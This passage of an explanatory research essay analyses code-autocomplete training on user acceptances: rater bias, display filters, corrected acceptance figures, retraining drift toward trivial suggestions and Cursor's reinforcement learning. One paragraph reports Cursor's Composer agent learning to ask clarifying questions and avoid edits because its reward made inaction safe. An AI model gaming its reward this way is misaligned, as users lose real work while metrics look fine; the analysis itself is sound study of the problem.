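The penalty also counts against ordinary grammatical sentences, which are probable whatever the message, so the first formula sometimes picked ungrammatical ones. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the opening words of a reply. For the second formula, they generated a long list of candidates by likelihood and then re-ranked it. Neither method required retraining the model on a new objective. On the film data, the first formula more than tripled the share of distinct words in the output, from 0.56% to 1.84%, though the output was still very repetitive.

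In a test on 1,000 Twitter messages, human judges preferred the re-ranked replies to the baseline's by a modest margin. But the judges had been told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the test confirms that the replies became more specific, but not whether people would like them better without that instruction.

Both systems used small networks that current models surpassed long ago, and a modern assistant can easily answer a question about its name. The many-intentions argument still applies when the context doesn't make clear what the user intends, which is often true of a half-written email or an empty function.

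### Raters' preference for familiar text

Developers now usually train a language model further on people's judgments of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who make these judgments favour familiar wording, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The researchers measured familiarity as the probability that a base model, one without this further training, assigns to the text.

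In HelpSteer, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model, when the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more familiar one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%, one dataset used GPT-4's judgments, and the comparisons do not hold correctness constant. Even in HelpSteer, raters may have preferred familiar wording because it was clearer, which is a real merit.

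Zhang and colleagues also derive what such a bias would do in training. They treat the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training balances this reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

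Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the share of the most common answers. If four equally good answers start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and γ is 3, they end at 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. (The 3 is only for illustration. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, come from probabilities averaged per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so they do not fit straight into the formula.)

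Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between answers. Most of the loss of variety therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

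Later work also finds that models lose variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models trained through the same three stages, one of which lost its variety in supervised fine-tuning and the other in preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short stories by two families of small models became more predictable, and that almost all of the increase happened during supervised fine-tuning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. An autocomplete model may therefore be bland because of the examples it imitated, and a vendor would need to compare versions from before and after training on acceptances to find out.

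Raters' habits are also only indirect evidence about autocomplete. Raters compare finished answers, while a person using autocomplete usually has something in mind to write. And familiar text isn't always generic, since the most predictable next line of a program may fit only that program.

### Boilerplate that people want typed

Much of what people write is conventional, and they are often glad to have a tool type it. Someone who only wants to say "Sounds good" can tap that suggestion and send exactly the reply they intended. Kannan and colleagues report that people used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from Google's Inbox app on phones. In their initial study, about a quarter of email replies had 20 tokens or fewer.

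The same is true of *boilerplate*, the standard passages that a program needs and that hardly vary. When a programmer has typed the first line of a constructor that takes a name, an age and an email address, the next three lines almost always store those values. If they take 15 seconds to type and 2 to check, and she accepts them 95% of the time, the suggestion saves about 12 seconds on average. A penalty on common text would barely affect this suggestion, because it is predictable from the context, which leaves only one sensible continuation. But a licence notice that opens every file in a project is common by any measure, and the same penalty could lower its ranking even though programmers don't want to type it by hand.

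A better test is to compare the accepted suggestion with what the user would have written if the tool had shown nothing. Useful boilerplate supplies a substantial part of that text with clearly less effort than typing it, and a trivial suggestion does not. The answer can differ between two people who accept the same words:

| Accepted suggestion | What the user would have written | Result |
|---|---|---|
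| Three lines of a constructor | The same three lines | Saves most of the typing |
| "Sounds good" | "Sounds good" | Saves a few seconds on a phone |
| "Sounds good" | "Sounds good, I'll move the room booking" | Saves two words if she adds the rest; otherwise her colleague never learns about the room |
| `raise ValueError("Invalid input")` | An error that names the missing field | Saves part of a line if she rewrites the message; otherwise the error is less useful |
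| A closing bracket | A closing bracket | Saves one keystroke, less the time to notice it |

The acceptance log records the first column but not the second. If she went back to add the room booking, her later edits would show it. If she sent "Sounds good" as it was, neither the log nor the finished email would show that she had meant to say more.

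## How showing fewer suggestions raises the acceptance rate

A vendor can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, without improving any of them. The programmer in the earlier example accepted 10 of 40 suggestions, a rate of 25%. Suppose the tool had held back 20 of the 40. If she would have rejected all 20, her rate rises to 10 of 20, or 50%, and she loses nothing. If she would have accepted 3 of them, she accepts 7 of the remaining 20. Her rate still rises, to 35%, although the tool helps her 3 fewer times.

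The rate goes up whenever users would have accepted the hidden suggestions less often than average. This condition is easy to meet: in the example, the programmer could have wanted 4 of the 20 hidden suggestions and her rate would still go up. If the rate rises after a vendor adds a display filter, we can therefore conclude little without also knowing how many acceptances the filter lost.

### Copilot's contextual filter

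Copilot already had a filter in 2022. *copilot internals*, in which the programmer thakkarparth007 reverse-engineered its Visual Studio Code extension, describes how it worked. Before requesting a suggestion from the language model, the extension scored the situation with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The 11 features included the programming language, the user's reaction to the previous suggestion, the time since then, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 0.15, the extension sent no request and the user saw no suggestion.

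The weights were in the extension's code. A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one +0.932, presumably because a programmer who has just opened a parenthesis has something left to fill in. Swapping the first weight for the second would raise a score of 15% to about 55%. The code didn't show how GitHub had arrived at the weights. The score looks like an estimate of acceptance probability, but GitHub could have trained it to predict something else.

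GitHub (2023) described what sounds like the same filter, a small model on the user's machine that took into account whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. GitHub said it reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. According to GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding*, a more elaborate version released in July 2023 raised the acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms. GitHub did not say in the announcement whether users accepted more suggestions in total or only saw fewer.

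Copilot's filter ran before the model had written anything, so it could choose when to offer a suggestion but could not favor short suggestions over long ones. A filter that runs after generation can examine the text, so it can also change what kind of suggestion users see.

### Deciding before and after generation

Mozannar and colleagues' display filter, which they call conditional suggestion display from human feedback, does both. Each time the programmer pauses, it works as follows:

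1. A model estimates the acceptance probability from the code and the session, including the programmer's last five actions. No suggestion exists yet.
2. If this estimate is close enough to 0, the tool generates nothing. If it is close enough to 1, the tool generates a suggestion and shows it.
3. If the estimate is too uncertain, the tool generates a suggestion, and another model estimates the acceptance probability again with the suggestion's text, its length and Copilot's confidence in it. The tool shows the suggestion only if the new estimate reaches a threshold.

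A programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions is unlikely to accept the next one, whatever it contains, so the tool can skip generating it. But deciding before the suggestion is generated is less accurate. The model that didn't use the suggestion had an AUC of 0.631, compared with 0.795 for the one that did. Mozannar and colleagues also recommended a keyboard shortcut that would let programmers see a suggestion the filter had held back.

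The researchers searched for the combination of thresholds that would hide the most suggestions, provided that programmers had rejected at least a chosen share of those suggestions, such as 95%. They call this share the true negative rate, a term that normally means the share of all rejected suggestions that a filter catches.

The constraint limits mistakes as a share of hidden suggestions, so the number of lost acceptances can grow as the filter hides more. Suppose a programmer would accept 20 of every 100 suggestions, and the constraint requires that she would have rejected at least 95% of the hidden ones. A filter that hides 10 of the 100 can remove at most half an acceptance on average, or 2.5% of her acceptances. A filter that hides 60 can remove 3, or 15%, and still meet the constraint.

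The test used a held-out part of the Copilot logs, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues report a rate of 21.4% for the full set, although their counts (33,523 acceptances among 168,807 shown suggestions) give 19.9%. One setting of the filter hid 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. About half of the hidden suggestions (12.9% of the total) would never have needed generating. Another setting, which always waited for the suggestion to be generated before deciding whether to show it, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Among suggestions hidden at random, the rejected share would have been 77.5%.

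### A correction to the estimated gain

Mozannar and colleagues estimated that hiding 52.9% of suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. They expected this to be an overestimate, and a mistake in their formula is part of the reason.

Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter hides 529 of those 1,000, including 46 that programmers had accepted (8.7% of the 529). That leaves 179 acceptances among the 471 suggestions still shown, a rate of 38.0%. The published formula multiplies 52.9% by 8.7% to get 4.6%, the lost acceptances as a share of all 1,000 suggestions. But it then subtracts 4.6% of the 225 acceptances, which removes only about 10 instead of 46.

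The same correction applies to the milder setting, for which the paper reports a gain of 7.2 points:

| Per 1,000 suggestions | No filter | 25.3% hidden | 52.9% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Rejected | 775 | 535 | 292 |
| Acceptance rate, corrected | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Acceptance rate, published formula | 22.5% | 29.7% | 45.6% |

Mozannar and colleagues do not report the corrected rates, which are recalculated from their paper's published percentages. The corrected rates are still a large improvement, but the setting with the higher rate loses about a fifth of all accepted suggestions, and the milder one loses about 6%.

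### What happened when developers used filters

A test on old logs assumes that hiding one suggestion doesn't affect what happens afterwards. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes live experiments at JetBrains where this was false. In one experiment with about 3,500 Kotlin users, a model blocked roughly 20% of requests before generation, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. One likely reason is that a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing and soon triggers another request.

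JetBrains also tested a filter that runs after generation. It raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language, but reduced the share of code that came from completion by 10% to 14%. None of the three reductions was statistically significant, and each comparison had fewer than 300 users. But the share fell in all three comparisons, and *Control Models* treats the loss as real because offline tests had also found one. The sizes are plausible too. In the corrected figures for Copilot, a 26% relative rise in the acceptance rate came with a 6% loss of acceptances, and a 69% rise came with a 20% loss.

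JetBrains had earlier reported a better result in *AI Code Completion* (2025), where a filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40% while the share of completed code held steady. The two accounts may not conflict, since a 10% loss can look like no loss in a test too small to confirm it. The filters may also have differed. When training the earlier one, JetBrains gave less weight to accepted suggestions that the user later edited or deleted, so the filter was not predicting acceptance alone.

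Smaller studies have reported larger gains that are harder to interpret. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses signals such as typing speed and recent acceptances to decide whether to generate a suggestion. Before the filter was switched on, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards it blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 (34.2%).

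Filtering alone cannot account for this increase. At the old rate, the 2,190 requests would have led to about 403 acceptances. Even if the filter had kept all of them, the acceptance rate for the 1,422 suggestions shown would have been only about 28%. Perhaps people pay more attention to suggestions when fewer appear. But only nine developers used the tool regularly, and by the later period they may have been doing different work or have grown used to the tool.

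*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, the same team's study of delays, has a similar problem. When the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke, developers accepted 267 of 5,460, or 4.9%. With a fixed delay they accepted 15.4%, and with a delay that adapted to recent acceptances they accepted 192 of 1,032, or 18.6%. The adaptive phase therefore had 81% fewer suggestions and 28% fewer acceptances than the phase with no delay. The paper attributes the different totals partly to how much people used the tool in each phase. Without a count of hours worked, we can't tell whether the delays made developers miss any useful suggestions.

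A filter that hides the wrong suggestions can even lower the acceptance rate. De Moor and colleagues tried several filters on 74,000 requests from 34 developers, assigning one to each coding session. A logistic regression modelled on Copilot's filter dropped 29.4% of requests and had a reported acceptance rate of 0.62%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. Their best filter, a small language model that also used session data, dropped 34.4% and had a rate of 1.44%. It is unclear from the results whether these rates are percentages of requests or of shown suggestions. If they are percentages of requests, the best filter removed about a third of the suggestions without reducing acceptances, but if they are percentages of shown suggestions, it also lost about a third of the acceptances.

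### When silence helps the user

The time-saved formula supports hiding suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. Programmers accepted 8.7% of the suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues' stricter setting would have hidden. In the invented figures used earlier, a one-line suggestion needs a 20% chance of acceptance to break even, and a five-line block needs 16%. At 8.7%, showing the line would waste about 0.6 seconds on average, and showing the block would waste about 1.8 seconds. The programmer loses more time if the suggestion also breaks her concentration.

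The vendor also saves money. JetBrains shows users only 31% of the suggestions the model generates, and users accept 31% of those, so about nine in ten go unused.

This case weakens if rejected suggestions are useful. In the earlier example, a five-line block that jogs the programmer's memory even when she rejects it breaks even at about a 9% chance of acceptance, so hiding one with an 8.7% chance gains her almost nothing. De Moor and colleagues tried to allow for such cases when training their filters by counting a suggestion as wanted if the user had accepted it or requested it with a keyboard shortcut, even if she then rejected it. Requested but rejected suggestions made up 47% of the wanted suggestions in their test data. A filter trained on acceptance alone would have learned to hide them. A request does not prove that the suggestion helped, but it does show that the user was willing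 to be interrupted.

A cutoff on acceptance probability can also hide useful suggestions, as in the earlier example, where it removed the useful block and kept the bracket. A filter that runs after generation can therefore push a tool toward trivial suggestions even if the language model never changes. A low cutoff such as Copilot's 15% does less damage because it mainly removes suggestions that almost nobody would accept.

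Some programmers will lose more useful suggestions than others. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a filter trained on too little data from a programmer's kind of work can hide suggestions she would have found useful. A filter that relies on recent rejections may also keep withholding suggestions after she moves from a task where the tool didn't help to one where it would. JetBrains lets users set the filter's strictness to Creative, Balanced or Focused. In a support forum answer, *What does the Completion Policy do?*, JetBrains acknowledges that strict filtering can make it feel as though completion isn't working.

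These mistakes are hard to correct from the logs, which don't record whether a user would have accepted a hidden suggestion. JetBrains has to switch its filters off for some users to collect unbiased data for training new ones. Because this makes the product noticeably worse, the company has much less data for training the filter that runs after generation. A vendor that skipped this step would train each new filter only on suggestions that the old one had let through. The data has the same gap when the language model itself learns when not to make a suggestion, as Cursor's does.

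## What retraining on accepted suggestions does, round by round

Suppose a vendor trains each new model only on those of the current model's suggestions that users accepted. In a given context, the current model produces the suggestion *s* with probability pₜ(s), where *t* counts the rounds of retraining so far, and users accept it with probability a(s). Out of everything the model shows, a share pₜ(s) × a(s) is this suggestion followed by an acceptance. Adding up these shares for all suggestions gives the acceptance rate, Aₜ. Dividing one by the other gives the share of *s* in the accepted text. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, this is also how often it will produce *s*:

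pₜ₊₁(s) = pₜ(s) × a(s) ÷ Aₜ

A suggestion gains ground if users accept it more often than the average suggestion, and loses ground if they accept it less often. Each further round multiplies by a(s) again, so after *t* rounds

pₜ(s) ∝ p₀(s) × a(s)ᵗ

where ∝ means that the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

The rule assumes that the new model fits its data perfectly, that users accept each suggestion as often in the fifth round as in the first, that there is only one context, and that the vendor adds no human-written text.

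Reinforcement learning researchers call the same rule reward-weighted regression, which trains a new model on the old one's actions in proportion to the reward each earned. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proved that, with perfect fitting, the average reward never falls between rounds and eventually reaches the highest possible value. Developers use the method on language models too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several training methods, including STaR and ReST, in which a model generates outputs and then trains on those that earned a positive reward. Training this way makes the model produce more of whatever is rewarded, whether that is correct answers to mathematics problems or text that people accept.

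### Three suggestions over five rounds

Suppose that in one context the model produces only a short, a medium and a long suggestion. The figures are invented.

| Suggestion | Starting share | Acceptance probability | Characters | Accepted characters per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| Long | 30% | 25% | 200 | 50 |

Of the 1,000 suggestions the tool shows, 200 are short, 500 medium and 300 long. Users accept 120 of the short ones, 200 of the medium and 75 of the long, or 395 in total, an acceptance rate of 39.5%. The accepted text comes to 960 + 8,000 + 15,000 = 23,960 characters, or about 24.0 per suggestion shown. The vendor trains the next model on the 395 accepted suggestions, of which 30% are short, 51% medium and 19% long, and the next model produces suggestions in these proportions.

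| Rounds of retraining | Short | Medium | Long | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 39.5% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 51% | 19% | 43.2% | 19.1 |
| 2 | 42% | 47% | 11% | 46.8% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 49.9% | 11.9 |
| 4 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 52.6% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 74% | 24% | 1% | 54.6% | 8.2 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 4.8 |

The formula for *t* rounds gives the row for round 5 directly. The three products are 0.2 × 0.6⁵ = 0.01555, 0.5 × 0.4⁵ = 0.00512 and 0.3 × 0.25⁵ = 0.00029. Dividing each by their sum, 0.02096, gives 74%, 24% and 1%.

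The medium suggestion gains slightly in the first round because its acceptance probability of 40% is just above the average of 39.5%. By the second round the average has passed 40%, so the medium suggestion starts to lose share too. Each round, the acceptance rate rises by the variance of the acceptance probabilities divided by their mean, a rise of 3.7 points in the first round. It stops rising only when users are equally likely to accept everything the model still produces.

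A vendor watching the acceptance rate would see it rise five times in a row, while the accepted text per suggestion falls by about two-thirds. It falls because the short suggestion that replaces the long one yields an average of 4.8 accepted characters each time it is shown, instead of 50. This need not be bad for users, who may save more time with several single lines than with one block.

The speed of the drift depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for short and long suggestions. With rates of 60% for short and 25% for long, each round multiplies the odds of short against long by 0.60 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4, so they go from 2:3 to about 53:1 in five rounds. With rates of 41% and 40%, the odds would take 28 rounds to double. At the equal rates that Meta reported for single-line and multi-line suggestions, the mix would not change, and at Google's rates it would shift toward multi-line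 ones. However, these rates may not fit the rule, because it compares suggestions within the same context and both companies offered long suggestions at favourable moments.

With many contexts, the rule applies to each one separately, so long suggestions survive wherever users accept them at least as often as the alternatives. This also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. A real model uses the same weights for every context, so fitting one better can mean fitting another worse. Štrupl and colleagues note that errors then count for more in situations that are common and bring high rewards. A model trained on acceptances would presumably fit best where people already accept a lot, and worst in difficult contexts where they accept little. The table leaves out this effect.

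### Retraining on outputs that people choose

The best-developed theory of this process comes from research on image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four versions of an image, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged images have ended up in a public training dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each new model trains only on such choices. In the paper's mathematical model, a person sees *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where *r* is the output's reward, a measure of how much people like it.

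When *K* is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales. This is the filtered-retraining rule with e^r in place of the acceptance probability. A small *K* limits the change, because no output can become more than *K* times as probable in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward it could reach at the start. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. In the three-suggestion example, if users also accepted the long suggestion 60% of the time, the medium one would disappear and the model would settle at 40% short and 60% long, the same 2:3 ratio as before. The model therefore collapses onto a single suggestion only if users accept that suggestion more often than any other.

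They also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choice and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show a plane, planes came to dominate the generated images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same growth in planes under a similar setup.

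Another of their experiments is closer to autocomplete. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. Rewarding acceptance could affect length in the same way, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on length. However, a classifier made the choices in these experiments, so they can't show how strongly real users' choices would shift a model that writes code.

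Ferbach and colleagues assumed one fixed preference. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, switched at random between two preferences and proved that the model can keep producing a mixture of outputs if the preferences differ enough. Autocomplete users surely have different preferences too, but this may not protect them, because the outcome also depends on how the vendor collects its data.

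Suppose half the users accept short suggestions 80% of the time and long ones 10%, while the other half accept short ones 20% of the time and long ones 60%. If the vendor pools all accepted suggestions, only the average acceptance rates matter. Short suggestions average 50% and long ones 35%, so short suggestions gradually replace long ones. In Falahati and colleagues' model, every turn produces exactly one choice, so each preference supplies a fixed share of the training data. A vendor could imitate this by taking the same number of accepted suggestions from each group. In this example, the autocomplete model would then settle at about 68% short suggestions and 32% long.

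Users may also change their habits in response to the tool. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed a model in which people gradually come to prefer whatever they see most. If the vendor trains only on their choices, any output can eventually displace all the others, and one with a large enough early lead in both the generative model and people's preferences is certain to do so. If preferences stay fixed, the most acceptable output always displaces the others, provided it appears in the starting mix.

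Programmers may not behave like this. Someone who sees only one-word suggestions might get used to them and accept more, but she might equally stop reading them. The acceptance probability of the winning suggestions would then fall as they spread, and the drift would slow down.

### How Cursor trains its Tab model

The best-documented case of training a deployed autocomplete model on acceptance is Cursor's Tab, which predicts the user's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explained the method in September 2025, when Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, rather than adding a separate display filter like Copilot's. It therefore used a *policy gradient* method, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's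 weights to make high-reward actions more likely.

Jain illustrates the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An acceptance earns 0.75, a rejection −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the acceptance probability is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero, and so better than silence, exactly when *p* is above 25%.

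This formula doesn't include the suggestion's length. In the three-suggestion example, the short suggestion would get an average reward of 0.35, the medium one 0.15 and the long one 0. The model would gain nothing by showing the long suggestion instead of staying silent, even though the long one yields ten times as many accepted characters as the short one. A display filter with the same cutoff would still show the medium suggestion whenever the model produced it, but a model trained on this reward also learns what to write, and it would learn to write the short one.

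To train the model, Cursor needs to know how the average reward, J, changes with the model's weights, θ. The policy gradient theorem gives the answer:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(s | c, θ) × R(c, s)]

Here π is the probability that the model produces suggestion *s* in context *c*, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that suggestion more likely. Cursor multiplies it by the reward, averages over many suggestions (the E in the formula), and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. An acceptance therefore pushes the model toward the suggestion three times as strongly as a rejection pushes it away.

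Suppose users accept a suggestion 40% of the time. Over 100 showings, the acceptances push its probability up with a total weight of 40 × 0.75 = 30, and the rejections push it down with a total weight of 60 × 0.25 = 15, so the suggestion becomes more likely. At 10% acceptance, the totals are 7.5 up and 22.5 down, so it becomes less likely. The training doesn't require an estimate of the acceptance probability.

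Policy gradients can widen the gap between two suggestions that users accept equally often, whereas filtered retraining preserves their relative shares. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model that chooses directly from a list of outcomes. The push on each outcome is its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If users accept both suggestions more often than average, the more common one gets the larger push and its lead grows. The formula doesn't support the paper's further claim that collapse is unavoidable even when all rewards are equal. In that case no reward exceeds the average, so the average push is zero, although chance variation in the samples could still move the model.

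The theorem holds only for suggestions from the current model. After each update, the existing logs come from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions again. Jain said this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Each update presumably changes the model much less than a full round of retraining in the table does.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, warn that training on an older model's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data reduces this risk but can't make up for a flawed reward. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky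 edits. Cursor noticed it making fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer is a different product from Tab, but its problem came from a reward that made inaction safe, and Jain's illustration also gives silence a reward of 0.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions and the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Jain does not give the accept rate itself. If the old rate was 25%, users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75. In the same situations, the new model would have shown 79 suggestions, of which users would have accepted about 25 and rejected about 54.

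That would be a clear improvement if the accepted suggestions were as long and as useful as before, but the two percentages don't measure length or usefulness. A model that had moved toward trivial suggestions could produce the same figures, though there is no evidence that Tab did. Jain says that Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the illustration and also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Cursor has therefore not trained Tab on acceptance alone. Jain does not publish the full formula, so outsiders can't work out which lengths it favours.

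### A reproduction without users

Few researchers outside the vendors can study this kind of training, because they don't have millions of users. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming. The code-completion systems it describes use rewards based on existing code, such as how closely a completion matches the original text or how much the retrieved context helps the model predict that text, and none uses rewards based on whether a person accepts the suggestion. They rely on existing code partly because a completion is often a fragment that researchers can't test by running it alone.

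*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and ran live A/B tests in each phase to help choose between versions. These tests let users' reactions influence the model even when those reactions aren't part of its training data. A vendor that always released the version with the highest acceptance rate would be selecting whole models much as filtered retraining selects suggestions.

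The clearest public attempt to copy Cursor's method is RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). RLinf is a reinforcement learning framework, and its developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab and a rejection when the user made another edit or let 10 seconds pass. They had too few real users to train on these reports, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score each completion from 0 to 10 instead.

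After training on about 3,000 Python examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, raised its average score on 1,000 other examples from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 6.5. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

The result shows that this kind of training can raise the score it targets, but it provides no evidence about drift toward short suggestions. Unlike a person who is typing, DeepSeek had no other work that reading a long completion would interrupt. RLinf's developers had also removed examples with overly short completions from the data, and they do not report how the model's output length changed.

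### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the average of log(π(s) ÷ p₀(s)) over the trained model's suggestions. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

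At the best balance, moving a little probability from one suggestion to another can't improve the total. This requires R(s) − β log(π(s) ÷ p₀(s)) to have the same value for every suggestion. Solving for π gives

π(s) ∝ p₀(s) × e^(R(s)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. A large β keeps the exponent near zero, so the model stays close to where it started, while differences in reward dominate when β is small.

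The next table applies this to the three suggestions, using Jain's illustrative reward and leaving out the option of silence.

| Strength of penalty, β | Short | Medium | Long | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 39.5% | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 49% | 22% | 42.6% | 20.1 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 47.4% | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 24% | 3% | 54.0% | 9.0 |
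| 0.05 | 95% | 4% | 0.1% | 59.1% | 5.3 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 4.8 |

With β at 0.5, training stops after a modest shift and the model keeps most of its long suggestions. The shift is still toward the short suggestion, which still earns the highest reward. The penalty also holds back useful changes as much as harmful ones, so a vendor can't just set β very high. Jain's account of Tab mentions no such penalty, and RLinf's developers trained without one, relying on small steps to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

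A real model may concentrate more than these figures suggest. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks where every output is either right or wrong. In theory, as β approaches zero, the model should stop giving wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. Real models usually can't match that ideal, and when the penalty is weak, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. In his toy example, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions of right answers, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. His figures imply that training would favour the repetitive model once β falls below about 0.06.

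The penalty also works only as long as the vendor keeps measuring from the same starting model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that *t* rounds of retraining on people's choices have the same effect as one round of penalised training with β = 1/t, so each further round amounts to weakening the penalty. For filtered retraining, the reward in that equivalent round is the logarithm of the acceptance probability.

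A vendor could do the same thing by accident if it measured each release's penalty from the previous release. Each release would multiply the probabilities by e^(R/β) again, so *n* releases would have the same effect as one release with β divided by *n*. Five releases at β = 0.5 would each look cautious, but together they would match the row for β = 0.1, where 72% of the model's suggestions are short.

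## When trivial suggestions become a stable point

Repeated filtered retraining brings the model in the three-suggestion example ever closer to a stable point where it produces only the short suggestion.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of when retraining ends at such a point and how good the resulting model is. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

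### A bank that changes its borrowers

Suppose that when the bank predicts a default probability of *q* for a group of applicants, the share who default is 0.6 + 0.2*q*. (The numbers adapt a coin-tossing example from the same paper.) The bank first predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains on this result, predicts 74% and raises its interest rate. Then 74.8% default. The predictions approach 75%, which is stable because predicting 75% leads to 75% defaulting.

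To describe this in general, Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appears once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a piece of data *z*. The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

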